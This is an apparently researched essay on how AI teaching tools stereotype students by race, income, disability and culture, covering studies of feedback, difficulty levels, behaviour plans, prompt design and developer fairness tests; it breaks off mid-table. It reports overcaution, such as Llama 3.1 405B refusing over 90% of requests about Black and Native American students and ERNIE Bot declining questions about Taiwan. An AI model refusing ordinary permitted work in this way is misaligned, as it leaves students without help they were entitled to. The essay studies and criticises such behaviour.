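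A first step would be to show experienced teachers the comments without the labels and ask which would most improve the essay. The teachers would catch advice that doesn't suit the assignment, but they could still be wrong about what helps students.

A randomised trial would be better evidence. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports one on automated feedback in general, which tested a system called FeedbackWriter in a large undergraduate course. To test racial labels, researchers could randomly assign Black students to receive feedback that a model wrote either with the label "Black" or with no label. Graders who didn't know which version a student had received would then score the revised essay and a later essay that the student wrote without help.

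The trial should also include students of other races. If the feedback written for Black students helped White students just as much, the label would have led the model to write better feedback in general, and every student should get it.

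## Difficulty levels and discipline advice that vary with identity

A student's identity can also affect how difficult a model makes an explanation. Unlike a student's essay, a request to explain exchange rates to a Hispanic student contains no evidence of what the student can do, so any adjustment to the level has to be based on the student's stated ethnicity.

*LLMs are Biased Teachers* tested nine models this way, and used three of them (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024) in every experiment. Each request described the student with one of 27 labels for race or ethnicity, gender, disability, religion, national origin or income.

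The models either picked one of several ready-made explanations (the selection task) or wrote their own (the writing task). The researchers assembled more than 17,000 ready-made explanations at up to five levels of difficulty, including news stories rewritten for English learners.

The model was instructed to choose a difficulty level "based on your estimation of their abilities and experience", which comes close to asking it to guess ability from group membership. The results therefore apply best to tools that adjust difficulty automatically.

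The gaps were largest for income and disability, and smallest for gender and race or ethnicity, although the number of groups in each category may have affected this order. Even the racial differences in the selection task were too consistent to be due to chance.

The scores also leave out refusals, which the researchers removed from the data. In the selection task, Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose for more than 90% of requests about Black and Native American students, but for fewer than 20% of requests about any other group. A Black student using such a tool would usually have received no explanation, though the refusals may look like caution about race.

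### When harder material is also a fault

Some gaps in difficulty contradicted the usual stereotype. When GPT-4o chose between versions of a news story, it picked harder ones for physically disabled students than for able-bodied students, though it picked easier ones for female students than for male students. When it wrote its own explanations, it gave disabled students the simpler text. Gemini and Llama showed reverse bias in every category of the selection task. In the writing task, Gemini's results for race followed stereotypes, while GPT-4o's and Llama's were mixed.

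*LLMs are Biased Teachers* counts a shift toward either easier or harder texts as harmful, because students learn best at a particular level of difficulty. They can get lost in a text that is too hard and may learn nothing from one that is too easy. Physical disability has no bearing on how well someone reads the news, so raising or lowering the difficulty because of that label makes a poor match more likely.

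This seems right for a student whose ability the model doesn't know, but the two mistakes may not be equally harmful. A student who can't follow an explanation can ask for a simpler one, but a student who gets an easy explanation may never find out that a fuller one exists. Robbie Torney, a former teacher who now assesses AI tools for the nonprofit Common Sense Media, similarly said in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) that a struggling reader who gets easier text for a whole school year won't make progress towards grade-level text.

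The reverse bias in the selection task is also open to some doubt. The researchers included labels such as "beginner" and "expert" as a check, and many models picked easier explanations than expected for experts and for high-income students. GPT-4o's stated reason was that advanced students are best suited to high-level explanations. "High-level" can mean a brief overview, so choosing an easier explanation may not always reflect a low estimate of the student's ability.

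The writing task passed the same check, with reading levels rising from about grade 7 for a child to 13 for a college student and 20 for an expert. Its results probably deserve more weight. In that task, all three main models followed the stereotypes about income, disability and national origin.

### Profiles that combine several attributes

School records usually contain more than one fact about a student. Gupta and colleagues therefore gave models whole profiles, such as a low-income Black man from a rural area who attends an Ivy League university. They asked four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5-32B and GPT-OSS 20B) to explain competition maths problems and questions from the entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges.

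Single attributes had smaller effects than the 2.55-grade gap between the most and least privileged profiles. These are averages for GPT-4o-mini's explanations of the exam questions to American students:

| Attribute | Highest reading level | Lowest reading level | Gap in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| College | Ivy League, 11.49 | Other private, 10.51 | 0.98 |
| Disability | Able-bodied, 11.33 | Disabled, 10.57 | 0.76 |
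| Race or ethnicity | White, 11.34 | Partly Hispanic, 10.68 | 0.66 |
| Income | High, 11.23 | Low, 10.62 | 0.61 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that disadvantages compound, meaning that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. The 2.55-grade gap is weak evidence for this, because the four gaps in the table add up to 3.0 grades, so simple addition could produce a gap of that size.

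A comparison of Indian students is better evidence. High-income students at the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's most prestigious engineering colleges, got explanations 1.15 grades above those for low-income students at state colleges. The figures appear to come from GPT-4o-mini, which had separate gaps of 0.34 grades for college and 0.43 for income, or 0.77 together. The extra 0.38 could be a real interaction between college and income, but each combination probably covers only about ten profiles.

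The result for students within the IITs is more troubling. Low- and middle-income IIT students from disadvantaged castes got explanations of the exam questions about 0.9 grades simpler than those for their high-income, upper-caste classmates. Any real IIT student would already have done well in an exam of this kind to get in, which is strong evidence of ability.

### Race and caste on their own

The researchers made 928 comparisons between groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about 46 would look significant even if identity had no effect, so the researchers applied a statistical correction. After the correction, 209 comparisons were still significant. Income accounted for 34 of them, more than any other attribute.

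Race and caste showed no significant effect in most conditions. In an exception the paper highlights, GPT-4o's explanations of the maths problems were simpler for "Hispanic (partial)" profiles than for White (d = −0.31) or Native American (d = −0.24) ones. "Hispanic" was a separate category. On the exam questions, Qwen gave "Hispanic (partial)" profiles harder text than Native American ones.

The paper's summary of race omits another exception that appears in its full results. On the exam questions, GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade 11.34 for White students, 10.84 for Black students and 10.82 for Hispanic students. Both differences from White students remained significant after the correction. The race gap in the table above is slightly larger than the income gap, so race did make a difference for this model.

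The difference is modest, though. If you picked one explanation for a White student and one for a Black student at random, the White student's would have the higher reading level about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if race had no effect.

The difference is also less certain than the significance test suggests. The comparison used only 16 White and 17 Black profiles, and the test counted the 50 explanations for each profile as 50 separate students. The two groups may also have differed in other attributes, such as disability.

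The researchers also varied one attribute at a time while keeping the rest neutral. They report consistent gaps for income, college, disability, location and the language of schooling, but don't list race or caste among them.

The caste results don't follow the social hierarchy either. GPT-4o's explanations of the maths problems averaged grade 8.74 for students in the general category, the most privileged, and 9.08 for students from the "Other Backward Classes", an official category of disadvantaged castes. They averaged 8.66 for students from the Scheduled Castes, historically the most excluded.

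### Colleges and school languages as proxies

A model can treat groups differently without being told a student's race if something else in the profile is a proxy for race. Attendance at a historically Black college or university (HBCU) is one such proxy, because most HBCU students are Black. GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged a grade level of 10.89 for HBCU students and 11.49 for Ivy League students, a statistically significant gap.

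This result looks more like a bonus for the Ivy League than a penalty for Black colleges, though Gupta and colleagues treat it as a racial dimension of the bias. Students at leading state universities also averaged 10.89, and those at private colleges outside the Ivy League averaged only 10.51. A White student at a state university would therefore get simpler text than an Ivy League student, just as a Black student at an HBCU would.

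In India, the language of a student's schooling is a proxy for income and caste, since students at English-medium schools tend to have higher incomes and belong to higher castes. Three of the four models gave simpler explanations to students from Hindi- or regional-language schools. The effects were small (d = 0.14 to 0.26, or less than one grade) and mostly appeared on the maths problems. GPT-4o's gap was not significant after the correction.

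The paper makes some stronger claims about language that are hard to reconcile with its own data. For example, it reports that English-medium students received all the explanations in the top tenth for reading level on the maths problems, but the first two explanations in its list of Qwen's highest-scoring ones are for students from Hindi- or regional-language schools.

Those two explanations also score above grade 30, well beyond any real level of education. Equations probably distort the readability scores, so the averages are more reliable than the extremes.

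The language of someone's schooling, unlike caste, could be relevant to an explanation in English. Gupta and colleagues accept that simpler English might help some of these students, but object that the models had no evidence of how well the students read English. A Hindi-medium student may have spent three years reading engineering textbooks in English, so asking about her English would be more useful than guessing from her school.

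### The same reading level with different content

Even if two groups get explanations at the same reading level, one group's may still rely on stereotypes. Consider two made-up openings to a lesson on exchange rates:

- "Suppose your aunt sends money to Mexico."
- "Suppose your aunt takes money to Italy."

Each sentence has seven words and eleven syllables, so they have the same Flesch-Kincaid score, and a reading-level audit would find no difference between them. Either might suit a particular student. But if a model regularly used the first for Hispanic students and the second for White students, one group would read about supporting relatives abroad and the other about holidays.

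*LLMs are Biased Teachers* reports some of its smallest gaps in difficulty for race and ethnicity. Yet when GPT-4o explained border security for a Hispanic student, it suggested that such a student might have "personal or cultural connections to the topic". It did not suggest this for any other racial or ethnic group.

All the models also often answered in Spanish when the label was "Hispanic", although the request was in English and they answered in English for every other label. A Hispanic student who reads only English could not use these replies. They could also distort the measurements, because the readability formulas were designed for English and Spanish words tend to have more syllables. Any Spanish replies left in the averages would probably make the text for Hispanic students look more advanced than it was.

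Stereotypes about difficulty and content can also appear together. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student using two friends trading apples and oranges, while its explanation for a high-income student referred to international business and investments. The fruit example is a reasonable way to introduce rates, and it would help many students of any income. But the low-income student also needs to learn how currencies work, and her income is no reason to assume she can't.

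The paper gives only a few selected examples and no count of how often stereotyped content appeared, so readers can't tell whether the border security explanation was typical of what Hispanic students received.

### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

Teachers also use AI to write behaviour plans, which set out how to respond when a student is aggressive or disruptive. The advice in these plans matters far more than its reading level.

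In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) published a risk assessment of four AI assistants for teachers: Google's Gemini in Google Classroom, MagicSchool, Khanmigo and Curipod. It rated the category a moderate risk overall, but warned that the behaviour and special education plans these assistants generate could show bias based on a student's perceived background.

Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* describes the test that led to the warning about behaviour. The researchers gave Google's and MagicSchool's behaviour-plan tools the same description of a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, 50 times with names common among White Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans. Each set of names was half male and half female.

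For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and "consistent positive reinforcement". For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses, with positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors". Kareem's plan included only the advice "Clearly define expectations and teach replacement behaviors", with no mention of positive reinforcement or how to respond to aggression.

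Chalkbeat describes the plans for Black students as more punitive, but that seems too strong for these quotations. None of them recommends a punishment, and a teacher might well want to respond immediately to aggression. The clearer difference is that Annie's plan is calmer in tone and gives the teacher more guidance than Kareem's.

Torney told Prothero that when he read individual plans for students with Black-coded names, he thought they were "pretty good". He noticed the differences only when he compared all the plans for one group with all the plans for the other.

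The strength of the pattern is hard to judge because the press release and the two news reports don't include a significance test or the number of plans in each group that recommended de-escalation or positive reinforcement. With 50 plans per group, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. If the 50 were split between the two tools, that threshold would be higher for each tool.

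The published examples also differ in more than race. Annie is a girl's name and Kareem is a boy's, so gender could explain part of the difference between their plans. The name Kareem may also suggest a Muslim family. A plan for a boy with a typically White name would be a fairer comparison, but the news reports don't quote one.

Names affected feedback only slightly and inconsistently in the essay study by Tan and colleagues, which is another reason for caution. Names might matter more in a behaviour plan, because the model has little other information about the student. But it would take a larger test with published data to show how common the pattern is.

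Google and MagicSchool both said they couldn't reproduce the result. The news reports don't describe how either company tried or how many times it ran the request, so their claim is also difficult to assess. The companies may have used later versions of their tools than the researchers did.

Google nevertheless turned off the Google Classroom shortcut that prompted teachers to generate behaviour strategies, while it did more testing. That was probably sensible. According to Chalkbeat, American schools already suspend Black students at higher rates than White students, and punish them more harshly for offences that depend on a teacher's judgement, such as "disruptive behavior". Even a small bias in the advice could add to these differences if many teachers followed it.

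MagicSchool, whose website had advertised its assistant as "unbiased", said it would work with Common Sense Media on detecting bias. It added that it already tells teachers not to enter students' names.

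## Changing what the model is told about the student

Leaving out a student's name, as MagicSchool recommends, removes one thing a model could respond to. But a teacher who wants a problem to suit a particular student still has to tell the model something about them, and different kinds of information lead to different mistakes.

### Four versions of one request

Go back to the teacher who wants a fractions problem for a Mexican American girl in fifth grade. Suppose she always begins with "Write a word problem for a fifth grader that involves multiplying two fractions." She could stop there or add something about the student:

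| Design | What the teacher adds |
|---|---|
| Group label | "The student is Mexican American." |
| No identity | Nothing |
| Interests | "She likes skateboarding and making videos." |
| Local details | "She films her friends skateboarding and trims the clips on her phone. Most clips last less than a minute, and she keeps the part with the trick." |

Given the group label, the model could still commit all four faults described earlier. It could invent a Mexican custom, use a real one that this girl's family doesn't follow, give tacos to every student with the same label, or make the work easier. Naming the skill in the request makes easier work less likely, but the model could still choose simpler numbers. The label helps prevent almost no mistakes except ignoring her background altogether.

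If the teacher leaves the student's identity out of the request, the model can't treat her differently from a classmate because of her ethnicity, since the teacher would type the same words for both. The problems it writes for them might still differ by chance. But the model also has no information about her interests, so a problem about skateboarding or the tooth fairy would suit her only by luck.

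If the teacher adds interests the girl herself mentioned, the topic no longer depends on her ethnicity. The model can still use them poorly. "After skateboarding, Ana eats two thirds of the three quarters of a pizza that is left" mentions her hobby, but the fractions don't describe anything she measures while skateboarding.

The local details lead almost directly to the problem about trimming a clip. They leave little for the model to infer about the girl, so most of the remaining risk comes from the details themselves. They may be wrong because the teacher misunderstood what she does, or out of date because she gave up skateboarding in the spring. Details that fit only one student can also identify her to anyone who sees the request.

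Nobody seems to have tested all four designs on the same students, so the evidence for each has to come from separate studies.

### Leaving identity out

MagicSchool requires teachers to agree not to enter students' names or personal information, and gives a lower risk of bias as one reason. That makes sense for behaviour plans. According to Education Week (2025), the differences in Common Sense Media's test came from what the tools inferred about race and gender from students' names. Leaving out the names would have prevented those inferences, and the teacher would have lost nothing, because a name doesn't explain why a student is disruptive.

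For a maths problem, the teacher can ask the model to write "the student" and then replace that with a name herself. The name then can't affect what the model writes, and the model doesn't choose one either.

MagicSchool's newer guidance is less strict. The company now tells users that school districts control what data they use in its tools, "including student information for personalized use cases", and encourages them to minimise unnecessary personal details. The guidance doesn't mention ethnicity, and a district could have good reasons to include something like a student's reading level. But if a district connects its records to a tool, teachers no longer decide everything the model receives, even if they leave out a student's name.

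Even without names or records, a prompt can contain proxies for a student's ethnicity. "Translate this worksheet into Spanish for a student at César Chávez Elementary" doesn't include the student's name or ethnic group, but the ethnic group would be easy to guess. The teacher could leave out the school's name without losing anything useful, but she has to mention Spanish to get the translation. Similarly, a student's essay can reveal their first language, and the model can't give feedback without reading it.

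The other limit is that a neutral request will probably get a lesson with Western defaults, as the *CULTURE-GEN* results suggested. If a model usually writes problems about an American child who gets money from the tooth fairy, children who grew up with the tooth fairy receive culturally tailored problems without anyone asking for them.

These defaults also depend on who made the model. *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* defines a model's default as its answer to a plain request, before the user rewords the request or edits the result. One of the teachers interviewed, at a primary school in Taiwan, used Doubao and ERNIE Bot from mainland China as well as ChatGPT. He said the Chinese products used mainland expressions and writing conventions, and ERNIE Bot declined to answer some of his questions about Taiwan. The same neutral request could therefore produce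 different defaults for his students, depending on the product.

Leaving a student's ethnicity or culture out of the prompt is a good rule for tasks where it should make no difference, such as behaviour plans. It is less useful to a teacher who wants material her students will recognise.

### Asking about interests

Walkington and colleagues give the most detailed account of teachers tailoring problems to students' interests. Seven middle school teachers first took a two-hour training session, which included a survey and interview questions for finding out what students liked. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite problems from their existing maths curriculum. They usually made two versions of each problem, such as one about sports and one about food, and let students choose.

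The teachers produced 143 problems, which took an average of 3.9 prompts and about four minutes each. At that rate, a ten-problem assignment would take 40 minutes, and a separate assignment for each student in a class of 25 would take almost 17 hours. The researchers had hoped for four versions of every problem but soon found this unworkable.

The teachers spent much of that time on corrections. ChatGPT wrote a problem about buying curtain rods, and a teacher asked for something seventh graders would buy, so the curtain rods became posters. Another teacher pointed out that nobody can have half a coin. Teachers also objected to a problem that tracked a person's weight, and to one in which ChatGPT had replaced a boy and a girl with two boys. The teachers had discussed bias in their training, and researchers watched them work, so they may have been more careful than usual.

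On a scale from 1 to 5, students gave the tailored problems an average of 2.46 for interest and 2.53 for how closely the problems matched their own interests. The study had no control group and students never rated the original problems, so these low scores don't show that tailoring failed.

Of the 406 written comments that clearly expressed an opinion, 243 called the problem uninteresting. Some of these students just disliked maths, but others objected to the topic. A problem about Roblox didn't interest a student who doesn't play it, and one student wanted "cute harp seals" instead.

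The researchers also asked whether a problem misrepresented the student's interest. Thirteen comments described an unrealistic situation, including one from a student who liked TikTok's shop but wouldn't buy earbuds there. Another five said the numbers were wrong, for example because headphones cost less than the problem stated. So the students who explained their objections complained far more about the choice of topic than about its accuracy.

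Few of the students said that a name or a place had made a problem interesting. This is slight evidence against relying on familiar names, the detail that models change most readily when adapting problems to a culture. But 72% of the students who gave their race or ethnicity were White, and names may matter more to children who seldom see their own in a textbook.

A popular interest can also be a bad match for the mathematics. During the research, ChatGPT suggested Minecraft for a lesson on circles, as Aniefuna reported in *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* The game's world is made of blocks and has no true circles. Walkington told Aniefuna that her team was now looking at designing models with students so that the references "aren't cringe".

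Developers can train a model to write better problems instead of having teachers correct each one. In *EDUMATH*, Christ, Molitz and colleagues (2025) tried this for grades 3 to 5. They had Llama 3.3 70B write 3,012 word problems with solutions, each for a standard in Virginia's maths curriculum. Then 1,372 people who identified as American teachers checked whether the problems were solvable, had accurate solutions, were appropriate for school and matched the standard. At least two teachers checked each problem, and a third settled any disagreement.

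Google's Gemma 3 27B then checked the problems too. It could reject ones the teachers had approved but couldn't restore any they had rejected. About half the problems met all four criteria. The researchers trained the smaller Gemma 3 12B on these and 1,025 problems written by people. They also trained a filter to discard bad problems. Together, the training and the filter raised the share of problems that met all the criteria from 64% to 86%. Adding the filter to Qwen 3 30B, without training that model, raised the share from 87% to 95%.

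GPT-4o scored 93%, so the best system's lead over it could be due to chance. Gemma 3 27B helped choose the training data and also judged the final results, which may have favoured the trained model. More importantly for stereotyping, none of the four criteria concerned culture, so a problem about tacos and a piñata could pass them all no matter which student it was for.

Christ and colleagues also tested the Qwen-based system with students. At one school, 82 fourth graders solved one worksheet a week for four weeks. Each worksheet had one problem written by a person and one that the system wrote about a topic teachers thought the class would like. At another school, 12 children getting extra help with maths received problems about interests they had named in a survey. Students did about equally well on both kinds of problem and preferred the system's, including 11 of the 12 children at the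 second school.

The most common reason they gave was the topic. The human-written problems weren't tailored, so a teacher who wrote about the same topics might have done just as well. The result supports asking children what they like, at least to make problems more appealing, but it doesn't show whether they learned more.

### When an interest is a guess about a group

All of this assumes that the interests are the students' own. In Walkington and colleagues' study, teachers named a specific reference in 105 of their 415 follow-up prompts, and in another 99 they let ChatGPT choose one. They often asked for something popular with an age group, such as a brand that 12- to 14-year-olds like. They also tried to include topics for different genders, though the researchers had asked them not to assume that one topic would appeal to every boy or every girl.

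"Popular with 12-year-olds" is a group label, though a fairly harmless one. A teacher could also assume an interest from ethnicity, writing "She likes soccer" because the girl is Mexican American. The request would look like the interests design and contain no ethnic label, but it would already contain the stereotype. The model couldn't detect this, and neither could anyone checking the request for mentions of race.

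Asking the girl prevents this, but her answer could still reveal her ethnicity. If she says she plays in a mariachi band, a model may associate the band with tacos and piñatas and add those too. The problem would then contain two guesses about her alongside one fact. "She plays the trumpet in a band and practises for three quarters of an hour" gives the model more detail to use and suggests less about the rest of her life.

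### Details from people who know the place

Sometimes the model lacks information about a community rather than about one student's hobbies. *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* is based on interviews with 30 teachers who often used AI, ten each from South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. The researchers grouped the teachers' tasks by how much work it took to get something usable. Emails to parents usually needed only small edits. Culturally relevant activities took much more work, and six teachers described rewording their requests at length or adding their own knowledge. Eight teachers, seven from South Africa and one from Taiwan, described the tools failing completely with local languages or traditions.

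A South African teacher of English described ChatGPT-style tools as vague about culture, so she added cultural details herself, using what she knew about her students' home lives. To make Shakespeare more relatable, she drew a comparison with marriage in cultures that don't accept divorce, where, she said, a wife might poison her husband instead. She mentioned Zulu culture as one where people can't easily leave a marriage.

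The comparison might hold a class's attention, and the teacher understands her students far better than a model does. But it also generalises about Zulu families, and some Zulu students might not recognise their own parents in it. A local teacher's views are usually better informed than a model's associations, but she can stereotype too. She would have to ask her students how the comparison seems to them.

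A kindergarten teacher in Taiwan had a different problem when she was preparing materials about Indigenous food. ChatGPT couldn't tell apart two of the dishes, both raw meat marinated with millet. They come from different communities, have different names and marinate for different lengths of time. There was little about them online, so she usually consulted village elders.

The researchers class this as a gap that no effort by the teacher can close, which seems too pessimistic for some tasks. Once the elders have explained the two dishes, she can include their explanation in her request and ask for a counting activity about how long each one marinates. The model doesn't need prior knowledge of a dish to write arithmetic problems about it. She would still have to check anything the model added, because the researchers point out that a model can adopt a teacher's framing without having the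 knowledge to act on it.

Supplying details about a student doesn't help when the model can't write the student's language. A South African teacher asked ChatGPT to explain concepts in Sepedi, the home language of many of his students. The answers didn't make sense, and some were in Sesotho, a related language, so he went back to English. The study that reports this names the products but not their versions, so current models may do better.

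Nyaaba, Kyeremeh and colleagues (2026), in *GenAITEd Ghana*, tried to build local knowledge into the software so that users wouldn't have to type it in. Their prototype is for Ghanaian teacher-training colleges. When someone asks a question, it finds the relevant part of the national curriculum, including the grade level and what students should learn. It puts this into a template with Ghanaian names, situations, proverbs and classroom terms, and sends the result to a language model, usually GPT-4 Turbo. Lecturers can also set up their own assistants by choosing the subject, tone and voice. One assistant, "Mr. Nabang", is modelled on an art teacher.

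The link to the curriculum is probably the most useful part. The models in Suchdev and Lovato's audit kept American terms like "third-graders" in problems for other countries. A system that looks up the Ghanaian curriculum has the local grade names and the content for each grade.

The names and proverbs are less convincing because they tailor lessons to a whole country, and Ghana has many ethnic groups and languages. A Twi proverb may be unfamiliar to a student who speaks Dagbani at home. The lessons could also become repetitive if the template relies on a short list, even if each proverb is authentic.

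Five Ghanaian teacher educators watched a recorded demonstration and filled in a questionnaire. They were positive about the system's fit with the curriculum and local needs, but worried that trainee teachers might rely on it too much. No students took part in the evaluation, so it can't show whether the lessons suited them or taught them more.

### Letting students describe themselves

A student could also decide what the model should know about her background. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026) explored this in a two-day workshop with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic people aged 18 to 24. The participants tried ChatGPT and then designed features they would want in a mental health chatbot.

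Their complaints are relevant to two of the designs above. Without information about identity, ChatGPT gave generic advice. When a Black participant asked about his social anxiety, which came from having been in a minority at school, ChatGPT gave him general encouragement and didn't ask about his situation.

Stating the student's identity didn't reliably help. One participant, an Asian international student, began with a paragraph giving their age, gender and country of origin. Although this information was accurate, ChatGPT still treated them as a member of a group they didn't belong to, describing them as an immigrant building a life in a new country and comparing them with the adult children of immigrants.

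The participants wanted the chatbot to ask instead of assuming. One group designed a form with questions about ethnicity, immigration history, values and family life, which would appear at the start and again from time to time. The chatbot would save the answers for later conversations, and users could update them whenever their circumstances changed.

Only part of this applies to schools. Family and background may be central to why someone feels anxious, but they have much less to do with how to multiply fractions. Also, the participants were adults deciding what to disclose about themselves. A ten-year-old who gets a form from her teacher may not feel free to leave it blank, and she is unlikely to think about who might see her answers later. Even the adults seldom raised privacy, and one assumed that whatever she told a chatbot stayed there.

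A saved answer about ethnicity would also add a group label to every request, as the stored profiles discussed earlier do. Laws on student data may restrict that too. The form was only a mock-up, so although these 13 people wanted one, the workshop didn't test whether it would have improved the advice they got.

Asking does seem to carry over, as does the ability to correct a wrong assumption. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a system should explain why it wants information, and that users could describe relevant circumstances without revealing their identity. A form for fifth graders could ask what they do after school, what they count or measure there, and which languages they like to read in. It could also ask whether they want their family's traditions in their schoolwork at all. An answer like "I help at my aunt's taco stand on Saturdays" would justify a problem about tacos without the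 student having to state her ethnicity.

Sun, Craig and colleagues (2025) propose nearly the opposite in *AI-Agents for Culturally Diverse Online Higher Education Environments*, a review chapter about online universities. They describe tutors that would infer a student's emotions from cameras, microphones and stored records, then adapt to the student's culture. If a student looked frustrated, for example, the tutor could offer encouragement or "culturally relevant examples". They acknowledge the risks of data breaches and biased responses, and report no trial of such a tutor.

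People from different cultures can express the same feeling differently, but a tutor that uses this fact has to guess both what a facial expression usually means in the student's culture and whether this student fits the pattern. A tutor that treats looking away as a sign of respect in Mexican American students could easily miss that the girl with the skateboarding clips is looking away because she is lost. Asking "Would you like me to explain that another way?" would be more reliable, and it wouldn't require a camera or knowing her ethnicity.

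## Instructions, automatic checks and teacher review

A model may still write a stereotyped draft no matter how carefully a teacher describes the student. The teacher or the software company can try to prevent this by adding an instruction to the request, and the company that made the model can train it to stereotype less. A second model can check the draft, and the teacher can correct it before any student sees it.

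### Telling the model to avoid stereotypes

The simplest fix is to add one sentence of instruction to the prompt. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, giving Anthropic's models of the time questions that can elicit stereotyped answers. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to say who wasn't comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that it can't be determined, because the question doesn't give enough information.

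Adding the instruction "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" cut the largest model's bias score by about 43%. The score fell by about 84% when the model also wrote out how it could avoid stereotyping before it answered. Scores for race and ethnicity were fairly low even without the instruction, which left less room for improvement. Ganguli and colleagues suspect this is because the people who tried to provoke offensive answers during training concentrated on those categories.

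A fractions problem is a harder test because the model can't answer "unknown". It has to write about something, and if it drops the tacos, it will probably fall back on its usual American defaults. Ganguli and colleagues asked models to fill in a missing pronoun for a nurse or another worker. When told to avoid gender stereotypes, the largest model mostly chose a neutral pronoun. That is sensible for a pronoun, but the equivalent in a lesson would be to remove every cultural detail, including the aunt's taco stand where a student actually spends her Saturdays.

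An instruction can also overcorrect and replace one bias with the opposite one. In another experiment, a law professor asked models whether to admit a student to a popular class. The student's grades and test scores stayed the same while the stated race changed. With no instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than a White one. When the professor asked it to ignore race and it reasoned about fairness before answering, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student.

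The size and direction of the effect depended on how long Anthropic had trained the model on human feedback. Given the instruction, the model with very little of this training still put Black students 15 points behind, while the model with the most put them 10 points ahead.

Ganguli and colleagues point out that favouring Black applicants might be justified when a decision is meant to correct past injustice. Favouring Black students is harder to justify in essay feedback, where overcorrection would probably mean more of the excess praise that Tan and colleagues found. A teacher who asks a model to be especially fair to Black students could easily make that problem worse.

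An instruction can also draw attention to the student's identity. "Don't stereotype her because she is Mexican American" includes a label that the teacher might otherwise have left out. Even the label "White" increased identity language in the essay feedback described earlier, so a warning that names a group could do the same. A more general warning avoids the label but gives little guidance on what to write instead. "Use only the personal details in this request, and keep the problem at fifth-grade level" is more specific and doesn't mention identity.

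Researchers could easily compare these wordings by generating a few hundred problems with each, then counting the cultural details and checking the difficulty. Ganguli and colleagues didn't vary their wording systematically, and they warn that small changes can have large effects. They also cite an earlier study in which asking for reasoning, with the prompt "Let's think step by step", made GPT-3 models stereotype more.

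They found that instructions worked only on models with at least 22 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that limit. Current models follow instructions much better than any of these, so a well-chosen instruction should be more effective. But in the admissions experiment, the training that made the model more responsive to instructions also led it to overcorrect.

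### How OpenAI tests for different treatment by name

Model developers try to reduce stereotyping before anyone types a request. OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how a developer measures it. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied whether ChatGPT answers people differently depending on their names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

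Researchers took 1.1 million requests that people had sent to ChatGPT and had six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, generate new answers as if the users had different names. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers and judged whether giving one to, say, a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

One request shows why they needed so many pairs. A user asked for simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the model picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get teaching projects and the man will get engineering ones. That looks like an obvious stereotype, but the reverse will happen in another quarter of pairs. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

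$$H = P(\text{stereotype}) - P(\text{reverse stereotype})$$

In this example *H* is zero, which is correct because the name made no difference. ChatGPT's actual answers to the ECE request did vary with the name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers asked for "some" projects instead of "5".

For gender, *H* was below 0.1% on a random sample of requests. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian name.

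Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for better answers, seems to have reduced gender bias a great deal. Eloundou and colleagues also tested versions of the models from before this stage and found roughly 3 to 12 times as much gender bias as in the finished models. Asked "What is 44:4", the early version of GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa about adults and infants and one named Anthony about chromosomes. The finished model told both that the answer was 11.

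The 0.1% figure is weak reassurance for a school, because most requests to a chatbot leave little room for a stereotype, whereas a request for a story or a culturally tailored problem leaves plenty. The study also tested names, which affected essay feedback less than explicit labels did. For GPT-4o mini, gender stereotypes were about twice as common when the name was in ChatGPT's saved memories as when it was in the user's custom instructions. In its summary of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, OpenAI acknowledges that the study covered mainly English and common American names, and that information other than names probably matters too.

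OpenAI still runs a version of this test. The test now uses more than 600 difficult prompts, according to the *GPT-5.6 system card*, a safety report from mid-2026. A user gives a name and then asks for something like a fairytale, and GPT-4o compares the answers. OpenAI chose prompts about ten times as likely as typical ones to produce biased answers, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in ordinary use.

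This version compares only male and female names, so a school can't learn from a good score whether Juan and John would get the same lesson. The choice of prompts is also a weakness, because OpenAI picked ones that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini. A newer model could do well on those and still stereotype in response to others.

### A second model as critic

Software can also check each draft before the teacher sees it. Usually, a second model looks for stereotypes and either criticises the draft or rewrites it. The draft improves only if the models detect the stereotype and fix it properly. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found that the models it tested were poor at both, because they were not sensitive to moral problems and did not use outside feedback effectively. A revision can also be superficial, as when a model that is told tacos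 are a stereotype replaces them with tamales.

The OpenAI study provides some evidence on how well a critic's judgements match people's. Eloundou and colleagues showed pairs of answers to human raters, half of them from each of the two groups in the comparison, and correlated their average ratings with those of several models. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship:

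| Names compared | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
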